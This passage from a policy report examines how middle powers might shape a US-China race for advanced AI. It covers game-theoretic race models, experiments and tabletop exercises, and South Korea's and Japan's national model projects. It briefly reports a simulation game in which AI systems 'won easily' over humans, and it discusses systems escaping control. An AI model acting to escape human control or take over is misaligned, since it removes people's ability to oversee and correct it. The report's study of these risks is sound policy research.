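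The 75% risk for three labs is an assumption that Gan took, along with the 18 months, from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then chose *κ* so that three labs would race at that speed, and the figures for two and four labs follow from that choice. Gan also tries a starting risk of 25%, which a common rule would reduce to 3.8%. Surveys of AI researchers have given median risks of 5% to 10%, but with a starting risk below about 12%, no value of *κ* makes the labs race at the assumed speed.

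The steep rise in the hurdle also depends on how Gan models the danger from a new lab. The main version divides a fixed total hazard among the labs, so each existing lab's share shrinks when another joins. Gan also considers a version in which each lab has its own fixed hazard. The formula then gives hurdles of about 7.5%, 8.3% and 8.0% for two, three and four labs, so a fourth lab gives the others no extra reason to hurry. Total risk still rises in Gan's calculations as the number of labs goes from one to five, because more systems could fail. This version seems closer to the case of a new national project, since a frontier model in Seoul would not make those in California less dangerous.

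The jump from 53% to 75% is a poor estimate of what a third country's entry would do, because the labs in Gan's model are equals within one country. Each newcomer has as much compute as the incumbents and starts level with them, which no middle-power developer could do. The labs also share a government that could impose a common rule on them, whereas no authority can do that for American, Chinese and French labs together.

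### Restraint, audits and open research

One lab's restraint has only a weak effect in this model, which limits what a middle power could achieve by leading by example. If one of the three labs cuts its capability research to the level of the common rule, the other two reduce theirs only from 50% of their compute to 35%. The risk falls from 75% to 57%, which is about 27% of the reduction that the rule would achieve if it bound all three. A smaller developer's restraint would presumably achieve less, because its rivals would already have less to fear from it.

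Gan applies the same reasoning to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the US President and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. Each company promises internal controls, a team to check them, an external auditor and oversight by an independent board committee. The accord is voluntary, carries no penalties and sets no limit on speed. In the model, it does not change each lab's incentive to hurry.

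Audits could still reduce the risk by making labs do more safety work. Gan raises every lab's safety share from 5% of compute to 25% and finds that the risk falls from 75% to about 54%, even though the labs respond by racing harder. Under a common rule, the same safety share would bring the risk to about 4%. A middle-power government could also reduce the risk considerably by persuading foreign developers to spend more on safety, without slowing anyone down.

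In this model, complete openness slows the race. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, because each lab's research would advance all of them equally. Each lab would then weigh the full danger of its own work, and all of them would slow to the pace set by the common rule. Real open releases are late and incomplete, which restores some of the incentive to race. They also reach foreign rivals, whom the model leaves out. That omission is the main issue for a French or South Korean developer deciding whether to publish its weights.

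### Dividing the same resources

In Gan's model, new competitors bring their own chips. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead models a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that matches or exceeds humans across a wide range of cognitive tasks, in which firms share a fixed pool of resources. Each firm must divide its share between speed and safety, and splitting the pool among more firms shifts resources towards speed. The fixed pool describes the short run well if every processor that goes to Seoul is one that California doesn't get. A middle power's purchases would then leave the world's total compute unchanged but make its use riskier.

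In the model, the expected value to a firm of reaching AGI turns from positive to negative once the number of firms passes a critical level, yet firms continue to race. Dziuda explained in an account by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. A government that feared American and Chinese AI could reason the same way about a national project.

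More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on risk depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number. Below it, extra resources can make AGI safer, because a developer with plenty of compute has enough for both speed and safety. Above it, they can make AGI riskier. A chip embargo could therefore increase the risk if it targets a small group of leaders, but reduce it in a crowded field.

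Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that an entrant can reduce the danger in some environments if it is a public project that puts safety ahead of speed. Such a project can offer a safer route to AGI and encourage private competitors to be more careful. Credible commitments by private firms can also make their rivals more careful. Gan is less optimistic, and finds that rivals may slow down or speed up in response to one lab's restraint, depending on the size of the prize. In Gan's main calibration, rivals don't respond to a small amount of restraint.

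This is the strongest support in the formal literature for a middle power building frontier AI, but the project would have to meet two demanding conditions. It would need a realistic chance of reaching AGI first, or rivals could ignore it. It would also have to stay cautious when it fell behind, even if ministers were under pressure to show results for the money.

In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) study when firms deploy a risky technology. They find that a race to the bottom becomes more likely as the firms' technologies become more alike. They also find the opposite problem, in which firms delay deployment to learn from a rival's experiments. A middle-power developer that adapts a Chinese open-weight model adds little variety, but other developers might learn something from one that pursued a different design.

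### When states would pause

The models above concern how fast developers go if they continue, whereas *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) examines when two states would stop. One state leads and the other lags, and each chooses between pausing work on superintelligence and racing towards it. A state that races is more likely to win, but if it wins, its system has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. *C* is the harm from a catastrophe, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1.

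Roussel and colleagues identify four "worlds". In Preemption, both states race, and in Safe Harmony, both pause. In the Trust world, each would pause if it expected the other to. In Subversion, the frontrunner pauses while the laggard races to overtake it.

Their formulas give thresholds for *C* when the winner takes everything, both states have a good idea of what superintelligence requires, and neither is ahead. If *C* is below about 1.6, both race. Between 1.6 and 8.9, they are in the Trust world, the dilemma that Katzke and Futerman believe the superpowers face. Above 8.9, each would pause whatever the other did.

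In this model, when one state is ahead, the two states stop racing at different values of *C*. If the frontrunner would win 88% of the time when both pause, it will pause regardless of what the laggard does once *C* passes about 1.4, but the laggard will keep racing until *C* reaches 3.6. Racing raises the laggard's chance of winning from 12% to 38% and brings the chance of catastrophe to about 6%. If the frontrunner would win 99% of the time, the laggard is still tempted to race, but doing so raises its chance of winning only to about 4%, and the chance of catastrophe is less than 1%.

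The model has only two players. Roussel and colleagues expect that adding players would leave less room for a moratorium, but they infer this from the Armstrong model and have not shown it. Fear of catastrophe also does not encourage restraint in every model. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the catastrophe enters every player's payoff and cancels out of the decision about when to deploy, so a larger catastrophe deters nobody. Whether fear encourages restraint depends on whether a state believes that its own restraint would make the catastrophe less likely, and a small state has the least reason to believe this.

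### Watching each other stop

Restraint is easier when rivals can see it. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that advance a technology until each decides to stop for good. Progress at the frontier risks ending all profits. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by a definite point, because a firm that stops there knows that its rival will see this and then prefer to stop too. The argument extends to any number of firms, so adding competitors need not prevent a halt, provided that all the firms are rational, each knows that the others are, and each can see what the others are doing.

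Those are strong conditions. If news travels slowly, or if a firm suspects that its rival will never stop, the firms may race until disaster strikes. An additional state can cause trouble without being reckless if the others are unsure whether it would stop.

A second model lets firms speed up and slow down. In Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed *g*, and a firm's top speed is 1. Danger arises only when the leading firm gets ahead of safety. Profits grow at rate *α* with a firm's own progress and shrink at rate *β* with its rival's. A single number, the effective hazard, sums up how dangerous a race would be:

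- Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), racing is an equilibrium and firms cannot keep to the pace of safety.
- Above (1 − *g*)*α*, pacing is an equilibrium and an unconditional race is not.
- Between the two, either can happen, depending on what each firm expects of the other.

With *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, so a hazard of 0.9 leaves both outcomes possible. If safety research sped up to *g* = 0.6, the cutoffs would drop to 0.4 and 0.8. An unconditional race would then no longer be an equilibrium if the hazard stayed at 0.9. Middle powers could help speed up safety research without having a frontier model, by funding work that all developers can use. However, if the danger grows steadily with the distance from safety but is slight enough, racing remains an equilibrium even when safety advances at almost top speed.

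### A follower that keeps going

In both of these models, only the leader's capability creates danger, so a firm that is behind can go at full speed without adding to the risk until it catches up. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a companion paper about two countries, the follower's systems can also cause a catastrophe. They are harmless until they can automate machine-learning engineering. After that, they pose the same hazards as the leader's, but the follower's safety knowledge grows half as fast.

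In the model, a rule that caps the leader's monthly risk lowers the risk posed by the leader's own systems from 75% to 65%. When the model includes an unrestrained follower, the same rule raises global risk from 80% to 97%, because it delays the leader late in the period, when systems are most dangerous and the follower has time to catch up.

Which treatment fits better depends on the catastrophe. If the main danger is that the first system past some threshold escapes control, a follower adds little risk. If the main danger is that someone uses a model to design a pathogen, a second developer with weaker safeguards adds a new risk even though its model came later.

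The follower in Gan's example starts six months behind and gets 81% of its early progress from diffusion, the spread of ideas from the leader. That share follows from the model's assumptions and has not been measured. If the leader stops, the follower takes 12 months to catch up instead of six, because it has less left to copy as the gap narrows. Middle-power developers that rely heavily on others' open models would probably slow down in the same way. But a US-China pause would make them more important, because even a distant follower can eventually catch up once the frontier stops moving.

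### Suppliers and testers

None of these models includes a country that sells chips or equipment to the racers, so its influence has to be inferred from the players' resources. Gan finds that halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, a rough stand-in for hardware restrictions, would lengthen its catch-up time by 1.3 months and allow the leader a longer pause, together lowering global risk by 4.8 percentage points. Halving diffusion would lower it by 11.2 points. A country that hosts a leader's model weights might therefore reduce risk more by guarding them well than by restricting hardware, though Gan doesn't compare the costs of the two policies.

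Suppliers could also help an agreement to last. When two countries pause, their stocks of chips keep growing, so the longer the pause lasts, the sooner a country that secretly restarts can reach the frozen frontier. In Gan's main example, where compute doubles every six months, cooperation can hold for almost 19 months. If compute doubled every three months, cooperation could hold for only about 11. By the same logic, Dutch and South Korean firms that slowed deliveries to both sides would give each more time to respond to cheating. An embargo on only one side could change the balance the agreement depends on.

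Testing states fit the models better, as monitors. In Gan's game, a pause works only if the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs each country no more than it gains from cooperating. At the start of the pause, a 32% chance of catching a secret restart in time is enough to deter one, although a country that cheated anyway would usually succeed. Halving the cost of monitoring extends cooperation from month 19 to about month 32, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the beginning. A neutral inspectorate that both sides trusted could be valuable out of proportion to its budget if it was cheaper or less intrusive than inspections by the rival.

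Fudenberg and Koh similarly find that when developers keep their best models private, evaluators who can see those models make pacing easier to sustain. Without them, a developer that cheats can build a larger lead the longer its rivals take to learn of a new model. In the Armstrong model, by contrast, information about capabilities makes the race more dangerous, because teams choose their precautions once and cannot respond to a rival's restraint. Testers can reduce the conflict between these two effects by choosing what to disclose. For example, an institute could confirm that a developer had not resumed training without telling the second-placed company how close it was to the first.

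## What experiments, simulation games and surveys show

The race models assume that developers work out their best move and then make it. Experiments can test whether people do this when a game rewards recklessness, although the players have far less at stake than a government would.

### A race between strangers

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online and paired them. Each player ran an imaginary company racing the other's to develop a technology. In every round, both players chose at the same time between a safe move, worth 1 step of progress, and an unsafe one, worth 1.5. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so the expected length was nine rounds. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players split them.

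Unsafe moves also earned more points immediately. An unsafe move earned 2.4 points against a careful rival and 2 against a reckless one, while a safe move earned 1 and 0.6. But the winner could lose everything at the end. The chance of this was the share of the winner's moves that had been unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The loser faced no such risk and kept the few points earned during the rounds.

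These payoffs make an occasional unsafe move very attractive. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, two players who are always careful tie and get 59 points each. If one of them makes a single unsafe move, that player wins by half a step with only a 10% risk of losing everything, and can expect about 99 points, while the careful player gets 8.6. But if both are reckless throughout, each can expect only about 7. With a maximum risk of 10%, two reckless players can expect about 61 points each, slightly more than two careful ones, so "unsafe" play in that group does not leave the pair worse off.

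Fernández Domingos and Han had registered their predictions before collecting data, which stops researchers from presenting a lucky finding as the one they were looking for. They expected players to be more careful with a 90% maximum than with a 60% maximum, but there was practically no difference. They also expected that people who took more risk in a gambling task beforehand would make more unsafe moves, and found no such link. They added the 10% group later, after seeing how the first players behaved. Its members made more unsafe moves than the other two groups, by about a third of a standard deviation. (One figure caption in the paper states the reverse, but the regression coefficients and the discussion both point to more unsafe play at 10%.)

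The findings that gave the paper its title came from an exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. In the fullest regression, a rival's unsafe move in the previous round raised the log-odds of an unsafe reply by 0.607 (standard error 0.192), which multiplies the odds by about 1.8 (95% interval roughly 1.3 to 2.7). A player otherwise equally likely to choose either move would choose the unsafe one about 65% of the time. The estimate applies to players who had just moved safely themselves and were in an average position in the race.

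The evidence about falling behind is weaker. Each step of lead lowered the log-odds of an unsafe move by 0.296, with a standard error of 0.149, which only just passes the usual test of statistical significance (*p* = 0.048). Without an adjustment for the player's first move, the estimate is −0.238 and doesn't pass (*p* = 0.113). It also describes only players in pairs that had both just moved safely. Adding the regression's interaction terms gives the estimate for each of the other histories:

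| Moves in the previous round | Change in log-odds of an unsafe move per step ahead |
|---|---|
| Both safe | −0.30 |
| Player safe, rival unsafe | −0.08 |
| Player unsafe, rival safe | +0.17 |
| Both unsafe | +0.21 |

Players who had just made an unsafe move were, if anything, more likely to make another when they were ahead. This may be partly because people who often move unsafely get ahead by doing so. The regression's standard errors are for the separate terms, not for these sums, so the differences between rows are uncertain too.

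Fernández Domingos and Han also ran the type of regression they had registered in advance, and in it the reaction to a rival's unsafe move (*p* = 0.057) and the effect of position (*p* = 0.064) both narrowly miss significance. They warn against reading any of these associations as causal, because each move depends on everything that happened earlier in the race. The reaction to a rival is the more believable result, partly because people in repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments also tend to copy the other player's last move.

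### From paired players to states

In this experiment, a reckless winner could lose everything, but the loser faced no danger. An AI catastrophe would also hit countries that had lost the race or never entered it, which gives them a reason to want restraint that no participant had.

Every race also had exactly two players under the same rules. Without solo or three-player races for comparison, the experiment can't show that competition made people reckless, let alone that a third competitor would make them more reckless. The players began level and could gain or lose at most half a step per round, whereas a middle-power developer would start far behind, and the leaders might not react to what it did.

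The participants were also very different from cabinet members. About 44% came from South Africa and 11% from Poland. Participants had two minutes for each decision and couldn't talk to their rivals, sign an agreement or call in an inspector. Governments can do all three, and they have officials whose job is to slow decisions down.

If governments do copy their rivals' last moves, a French or South Korean company that visibly skipped safety tests might loosen standards elsewhere, and a careful one might help to maintain them. But Fernández Domingos and Han found copying between close rivals who could see each other's choices, and secrecy or a wide gap in capability might weaken it.

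### AI agents with more rivals

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the same race to language models and then extended it to three, four and five companies. Fernández Domingos and Han are among the co-authors. In the larger races, two small OpenAI models each played against copies of themselves, making 6,120 decisions in 180 races. The table gives the share of moves that were unsafe:

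| Companies in the race | GPT-5-nano | GPT-5.4-nano |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 16.2% | 83.7% |
| Four | 26.8% | 87.0% |
| Five | 21.9% | 84.0% |

Neither model became steadily more reckless as the number of companies grew. But the payoffs changed along with the group size, so this is not evidence that extra competitors are harmless. When all *N* companies move safely, each earns 4/*N* − 1 points in that round, which is 0.33 points with three companies, 0 with four and −0.2 with five. The instructions also got longer as companies joined. Pham and colleagues ran no two-company races under these payoffs and do not claim to have isolated the effect of group size.

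The choice of model made a much bigger difference. In the original two-player race, GPT-5-nano made unsafe moves 17% of the time in the first five rounds, Claude Sonnet 5 22% and Claude Opus 5 33%, while three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%. Human players averaged 56% and varied far more between individuals. Claude Opus 5 made almost only unsafe moves when the maximum risk was 10%, and almost none when the risk was high. That is quite sensible play given the payoffs, and it shows that an average rate reveals little about a player's caution.

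Pham and colleagues also tested whether a model could follow the game by asking Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, 685 questions. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17% of the time. A model that makes these errors may appear to be taking a strategic risk when it has only miscalculated. The larger races used different models, which may not have made the same errors.

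Small changes in the instructions could outweigh every other factor. Pham and colleagues told some agents that their company's executive was cautious and others that the executive liked risk. Switching from the most cautious description to the most risk-seeking raised the unsafe share by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Human players' measured appetite for risk had almost no relation to how they played. A ministry that rehearsed a crisis with AI agents could therefore largely determine the result by rewriting one sentence of the prompt.

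### Simulation games about states

In tabletop exercises, people with relevant experience play the roles of governments and companies. The players discuss a developing crisis and announce what they will do, and a moderator decides what follows. Players can bargain, bluff and form alliances, all of which the online experiment left out. However, the results are much harder to measure, and the moderator's beliefs about the world affect every outcome.

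In Intelligence Rising, one of the longest-running exercises of this kind, teams represent the United States, China and AI developers such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a session in Paris with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. Within an hour, the American team had blocked all chip exports to China. The moderator said this had made a Chinese invasion of Taiwan more likely.

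The players chose the embargo, but it was the moderator who judged that this raised the chance of war. The session is therefore some evidence that experienced people turn to export controls when they feel they are in a race. It is much weaker evidence that such controls would lead to an invasion.

Cooperation has not always failed in Intelligence Rising. Three senior facilitators looked back on 43 games, in which international agreements and doubts about whether they would hold were recurring themes. Their recollections are useful for identifying what can go wrong, but not for estimating how likely it is, because nobody randomly assigned players to games with or without an agreement, or with or without a third state.

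The largest recent series of games, developed by the American research organisation RAND, has no team representing US allies. Each game is a two-hour exercise about a crisis caused by artificial general intelligence. Girven, describing the programme, counts 52 runs of nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player-hours, which implies about 13 players per session. *Infinite Potential*, by Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, reports on the runs about a robot insurgency. The players act as senior members of the US National Security Council. They can decide to consult Tokyo or London, but nobody in the room can refuse, bargain or make a counter-offer on an ally's behalf. The games can therefore show whether American players think of their allies, but not how much difference an ally would make.

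An AI Futures tabletop exercise that began about nine months before superintelligence included a player for Europe. China's leaders in this game feared both losing control of AI and American dominance, and they wanted a pause. But they had little to offer the American side, which had more compute and international influence and was unwilling to bargain. The AI systems won easily. In an earlier game with a similar scenario, the United States led an agreement to pause, and the humans won. China made a counterproposal in that game, but even trading partners such as Brazil were too afraid of Washington to support it. One comparison proves little, but it fits the view that middle powers would find it easier to join an American-led pause than to bring one about.

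The same China-led game suggests that a supplier's importance can change very quickly. After conventional missile strikes destroyed many of the data centres, a month of Taiwanese chip production represented a much larger share of the world's remaining compute. This made Taiwan more important without any increase in its output, and presumably also made it a more tempting target.

### European officials as players

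The most direct evidence about middle-power governments comes from three table-top exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the exercises, which RAND Europe developed with Britain's AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. In each country, fifteen to twenty senior officials played members of a national cabinet. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional, government-backed frontier model, to launch large-scale cyberattacks.

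The cabinet's connection to the developer made it awkward to act against the company. Doing so meant admitting that the government had failed to supervise it and accepting the economic cost of damaging a national asset. The officials also had no independent way to assess the model, so they relied on what the developer chose to tell them. A government that pays for sovereign AI might therefore get a company it is reluctant to regulate and doesn't know how to inspect. Serving officials found this conflict hard to resolve, but the exercises don't show how often it would arise, because the scenario's designers had written the state funding into the story.

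Shamir and colleagues suggest that governments use funding and procurement as leverage to get more information from developers. A state could, for example, make a grant for chips conditional on access for its own testers. It would need to set this condition before a crisis, while the company still wanted the money.

In the second half of the exercise, a rival released an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards. This removed the cabinet's leverage over FlowGPT's developer. Officials could still protect hospitals, power grids and government systems, and warn the organisations most at risk, but they had much less chance of controlling the model itself. A middle power's authority over its own developer is therefore less useful when criminals can download an equivalent model elsewhere.

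The officials disagreed about whether to share intelligence only with a few trusted allies or more widely, even with potential adversaries. They saw a need for international cooperation but found negotiations too slow to help during the crisis. Many also spent time arguing over whether the attacks amounted to a national emergency, so the officials afterwards named agreed thresholds for escalation as one of their priorities.

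The players in each session formed a single cabinet, so they could not learn how a rival government would respond to their choices. A Canadian exercise in spring 2025 had the same limitation. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* is based on a one-day discussion that the Canadian think tank organised with the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister. Participants from government, universities and business considered possible futures. The report urges governments to start preparing for the most difficult ones immediately, though it describes its findings as preliminary. This kind of planning can make a government less likely to freeze in a crisis, but it provides little evidence about whether Canada could calm a race between two larger countries.

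### What experts expect from cooperation

Ebner, Jamal and colleagues surveyed and interviewed experts for *Mitigating Catastrophic AI-Risks*, a student research project at the Geneva Graduate Institute. The experts named four main barriers to acting before a catastrophe: low political priority, missing legal authority, lack of technical knowledge and conflicting interests. Middle powers have the most control over the first three at home, but conflicting interests between Washington and Beijing are much harder for them to change.

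The experts trusted companies least, mainly because of the profit motive and a lack of transparency and accountability. They considered academic researchers and civil society groups the most trustworthy, but thought these groups had too little power to affect decisions. A public testing institute could in theory combine a researcher's credibility with a state's authority. The survey did not establish whether people would trust one, and trust might depend heavily on which state ran it.

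Ebner and colleagues conclude that the most feasible areas for cooperation in the near future are building expertise, reporting incidents and agreeing on common categories of risk. None of these requires a state to reveal sensitive technical details or share its compute. They also fall far short of an agreement to stop training a model. The project concentrates on Latin America and uses African Union members for comparison, so its findings apply poorly to South Korea or Britain, which have far more technical capacity. Experts' answers also can't substitute for those of voters, who would bear the consequences if a government gave up a national model or defied Washington.

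### The missing comparison

Players in both the human experiment and the simulation games watched their rivals closely. The online players apparently responded to a rival's last move, but raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% did not change how they played. The European exercises and the expert survey both point to a shortage of independent knowledge about AI systems. These results give some support to testing and monitoring by middle powers, though none of the studies measured whether information from a third party would slow a race.

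None of them isolates the effect of a middle power's entry either. That would take two versions of the same game, one of which adds a developer that is weaker than the leaders and friendly with one of them. The online race could be adapted fairly cheaply. A third player could start several steps behind, and a setback could wipe out everyone's earnings instead of only the winner's. In other versions, the third player could control the supply of faster moves, or see the leaders' hidden choices and decide what to report. Comparing these versions would show whether building, supplying and testing affect the leaders' behaviour differently, at least among people playing for small sums.

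## Case study: South Korea and Japan

South Korea and Japan both spend public money on home-grown AI models, depend on the United States for defence, and sell hardware that American AI companies need. South Korea wants a general-purpose model nearly as capable as China's best open-weight models. Japan is aiming more narrowly for a model that can run robots and factories.

### South Korea's elimination contest

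In June 2025, South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT invited developers to compete in its Sovereign AI Foundation Model Project. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that companies can adapt to specific tasks. According to AI Matters, up to five teams would start with 500 high-performance processors each, and successive evaluations would reduce them to two. Their models had to reach at least 95% of the performance of leading systems released in the previous six months, so the target would rise whenever American or Chinese companies released a better model.

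The ministry chose consortia led by LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Naver Cloud, NC AI and the startup Upstage. They shared 200 billion won (about $150 million) in support, according to The Korea Times' *5 consortia selected to carry out Korea's national AI foundation model project* (2025). The project's stated aim was to secure "digital sovereignty" using purely domestic technology.

In January 2026, the ministry ranked LG first and removed Naver Cloud for failing the sovereignty requirement, according to Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea's Sovereign AI Project as Naver Cloud Fails* (2026). Naver, one of the country's largest internet companies, had used encoder weights from Qwen, the open-weight family made by the Chinese company Alibaba. The encoder turns an image into numbers the rest of the model can process. The ministry also eliminated NC AI in that round. A consortium of 17 organisations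 led by the startup Motif Technologies then joined through an additional call, according to Digital Today's *Motif Technologies joins Korea's indigenous AI foundation model project*.

The second evaluation, in August 2026, eliminated Motif, even though its model had the highest score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks. Lee (2026), in *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*, gives the scores:

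| Team | Model | Index score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motif Technologies | Motif 3 | 47 | Eliminated |
| Upstage | Solar Open2 | 37 | Advanced |
| SK Telecom | A.X K2 | 35 | Advanced |
| LG AI Research | K-EXAONE 2.0 | 31 | Advanced |

According to the ministry, Motif 3 ranked tenth in the world and first outside the United States and China. But benchmarks counted for only 40 of the 100 points, with 35 for expert reviews and 25 for user ratings. *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut in national AI model project* (Lee, 2026) reports that the best and worst teams were only 4 points apart on benchmarks, 2.4 on expert reviews and 5 on user ratings. A different team led each category. The ministry said Motif was weaker on usability, and praised SK Telecom's large commercial deployments and Upstage's work with the web portal Daum. Motif objected and asked for the detailed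 scores.

The ministry would probably have kept Motif if it had cared only about catching up with the frontier, but the contest also rewarded models that Korean companies and citizens might use. LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage now each have about 1,000 Nvidia B200 processors for the second half of 2026, and the ministry plans to pick two finalists in February 2027.

### A much larger second project

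The ministry has since decided that this contest cannot produce a frontier model. *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026) traces the decision to April 2026, when Anthropic previewed Claude Mythos. Ryu Je-myung, the second vice minister of science, said the government and Korean companies agreed that the competition had entered a completely different phase. The companies told the ministry they would need to pool their resources to compete at that level.

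Under the new plan, the state would buy a stake worth 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) in whichever companies it selects. About 3.9 trillion won would pay for 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin processors, and 800 billion won would pay for training data. Private investors would also have to contribute. An opposition lawmaker put their share at 11 trillion won, according to *배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐…SPC 설립도 미확정"* (서, 2026). That would bring the total to roughly $12 billion, less than 2% of what Brookings expects five American companies to spend in 2026 alone.

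Bae Kyung-hoon, the science minister, told the National Assembly that the ministry had first planned to give the work to the contest's two finalists. It switched to an open call because giving a company more than 10,000 processors would have looked like favouritism. The Assembly passed the 2027 budget on 2 December 2026. The budget includes 4.6 trillion won for the processors, data and researchers behind a "top-tier" model (김, 2026, *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부…업계 "국산 AI 구매·활용도 중요"*). Work should begin in March 2027.

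In an interview published as *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진"* (안, 2026), Ryu said that even with this money, it was "unrealistic" to aim for parity with America's best-funded companies. He said a model close to China's best open ones was a reasonable goal and would solve a great many problems.

The $12 billion project is hard to justify on performance alone, because Korean companies can already download China's best open models for free. It makes more sense as a fallback, since a Korean model would remain available if Chinese companies stopped publishing their weights or Washington restricted access to American systems. Korean engineers would also know how they had trained it. Ryu called it a national security and strategic asset. Bae justified it partly by the need to respond to cyberattacks, as Lee (2026) notes in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*.

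Some of the developers are more ambitious. LG AI Research's co-head, Lim Woo-hyung, said the company had to make its model much larger to compete with frontier systems on equal terms, and that it aimed to match or beat rivals of the same size. *'국가대표 AI' 2차 관문 넘은 LG·SKT·업스테이지 "실사용·기술 경쟁력 높일 것"* (안 and 서, 2026) also reports that SK Telecom's latest model has 688 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), up from 519 billion in the previous version.

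Korean academics doubt that the country needs both projects. Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University expects companies and public agencies to abandon the contest's models if the frontier project produces something better. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University wants the ministry to define its target first, because next year's frontier will be different from today's. Ko Byoung-chul of Keimyung University argues that the government should be the first customer for Korean AI services so that startups can build a sales record.

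### The stake in American AI

South Korea makes far more money from other countries' AI than from its own. SK Hynix reported an operating profit of about 47 trillion won for 2025, largely because American companies bought so much memory for AI. That profit is ten times what the state plans to invest in its frontier project. Samsung sells to the same customers. The national pension fund is one of the largest shareholders in both companies, so American data-centre spending affects Korean retirement savings as well as exports and tax revenue.

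In October 2025, Samsung and SK signed letters of intent to supply OpenAI's Stargate data centres, with a target of 900,000 memory wafers a month. The science ministry is also a partner. OpenAI's *South Korea Economic Blueprint* (2025) praises the country for "balancing its own sovereign AI ecosystem with active frontier partnerships". OpenAI has a commercial interest in encouraging that balance because it needs Korean memory and wants Korean customers.

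Korean officials also see supplying the world as a national goal. Ha Jung-woo, vice chair of the National AI Strategy Committee, told Financial News that the committee would help make the country an "indispensable" part of the AI supply chain (*Supporting South Korea's Leap as an Indispensable Global AI Power*, 2026). If Seoul succeeds, it will have more influence over the leading developers, but it will also lose more if they slow down. A long pause in frontier training would probably reduce orders for memory chips. South Korea therefore has a financial reason to oppose a pause, even though any catastrophe would harm its people too.

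### Japan's model for robots

Japan has put most of its effort to build a national model into one company, Noetra. In July 2026, Noetra launched full-scale development of a multimodal model, which handles images, video and sound as well as text. Investment came from 44 companies and organisations, led by SoftBank, Sony, NEC and Honda. Their engineers work alongside staff from the AI company Preferred Networks and a national research institute, according to Honda's *Noetra Launches Full-Scale R&D for Japan-Developed Multimodal Foundation Model*.

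The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) may provide up to 1 trillion yen, about $6 billion. Jiji Press' *Japan to Provide Aid for Domestic AI Development Project* puts the first grant at 387.3 billion yen. This is a large sum for a project that does not aim to build the world's most capable general-purpose model. MT Newswires' *Noetra Launches Japan-Made Multimodal AI Model for Robotics* reports that Noetra plans to release a Japanese-language reasoning model in fiscal 2026, add more kinds of input by 2028, and then build a system that understands physical space.

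Robots suit Japan because its manufacturers have decades of production-line data and the country is short of workers. Japan was also finding it increasingly hard to catch up with American and Chinese companies on the most advanced models, including those for cyber defence, according to a Nikkei report that 快科技 summarised in *黄仁勋亲临站台 软银索尼本田等44家日企联手搞AI* (2026). Noetra therefore set out to build a general model for factories, where Japan might still have an advantage.

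Official documents give mainly industrial reasons for the programme. METI wants to strengthen manufacturing and energy efficiency. It will review the model's performance targets each year against widely used international benchmarks. NEDO, the research agency that runs the programme, says companies need a domestic model they can use while protecting their factory data. But its basic plan also mentions that "development competition is intensifying internationally". Hironobu Tamba, Noetra's chief executive, put it more strongly when he called the company a "last chance" for Japan (Stan, 2026, *Noetra's CEO calls his robot AI startup a 'last chance' for Japan*).

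Noetra's planned computing cluster will have about 27,500 Nvidia Rubin GPUs and 140 megawatts of capacity, and should be ready by mid-2028, according to NVIDIA (2026). Morgan Stanley expects Rubin GPUs to cost about $55,000 each (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia and Japan's Noetra consortium to build 140MW Rubin AI factory*). At that price, the GPUs would cost about $1.5 billion, equivalent to a quarter of the maximum public budget. Some of that money would probably go to South Korea, because Korean companies make most of the world's high-bandwidth memory and the cluster would need 220,000 stacks of it, eight for each GPU.

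IDC (2026), a market research firm, calls this "A Sovereignty Built on Dependence". Japan will own the model, but it couldn't replace or expand the cluster if the United States stopped exporting the chips. That weakness matters less for a model used in factories than for a frontier model, because a factory can keep using a two-year-old model that still does the job, while a frontier developer constantly needs new chips.

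### Rapidus and the American labs

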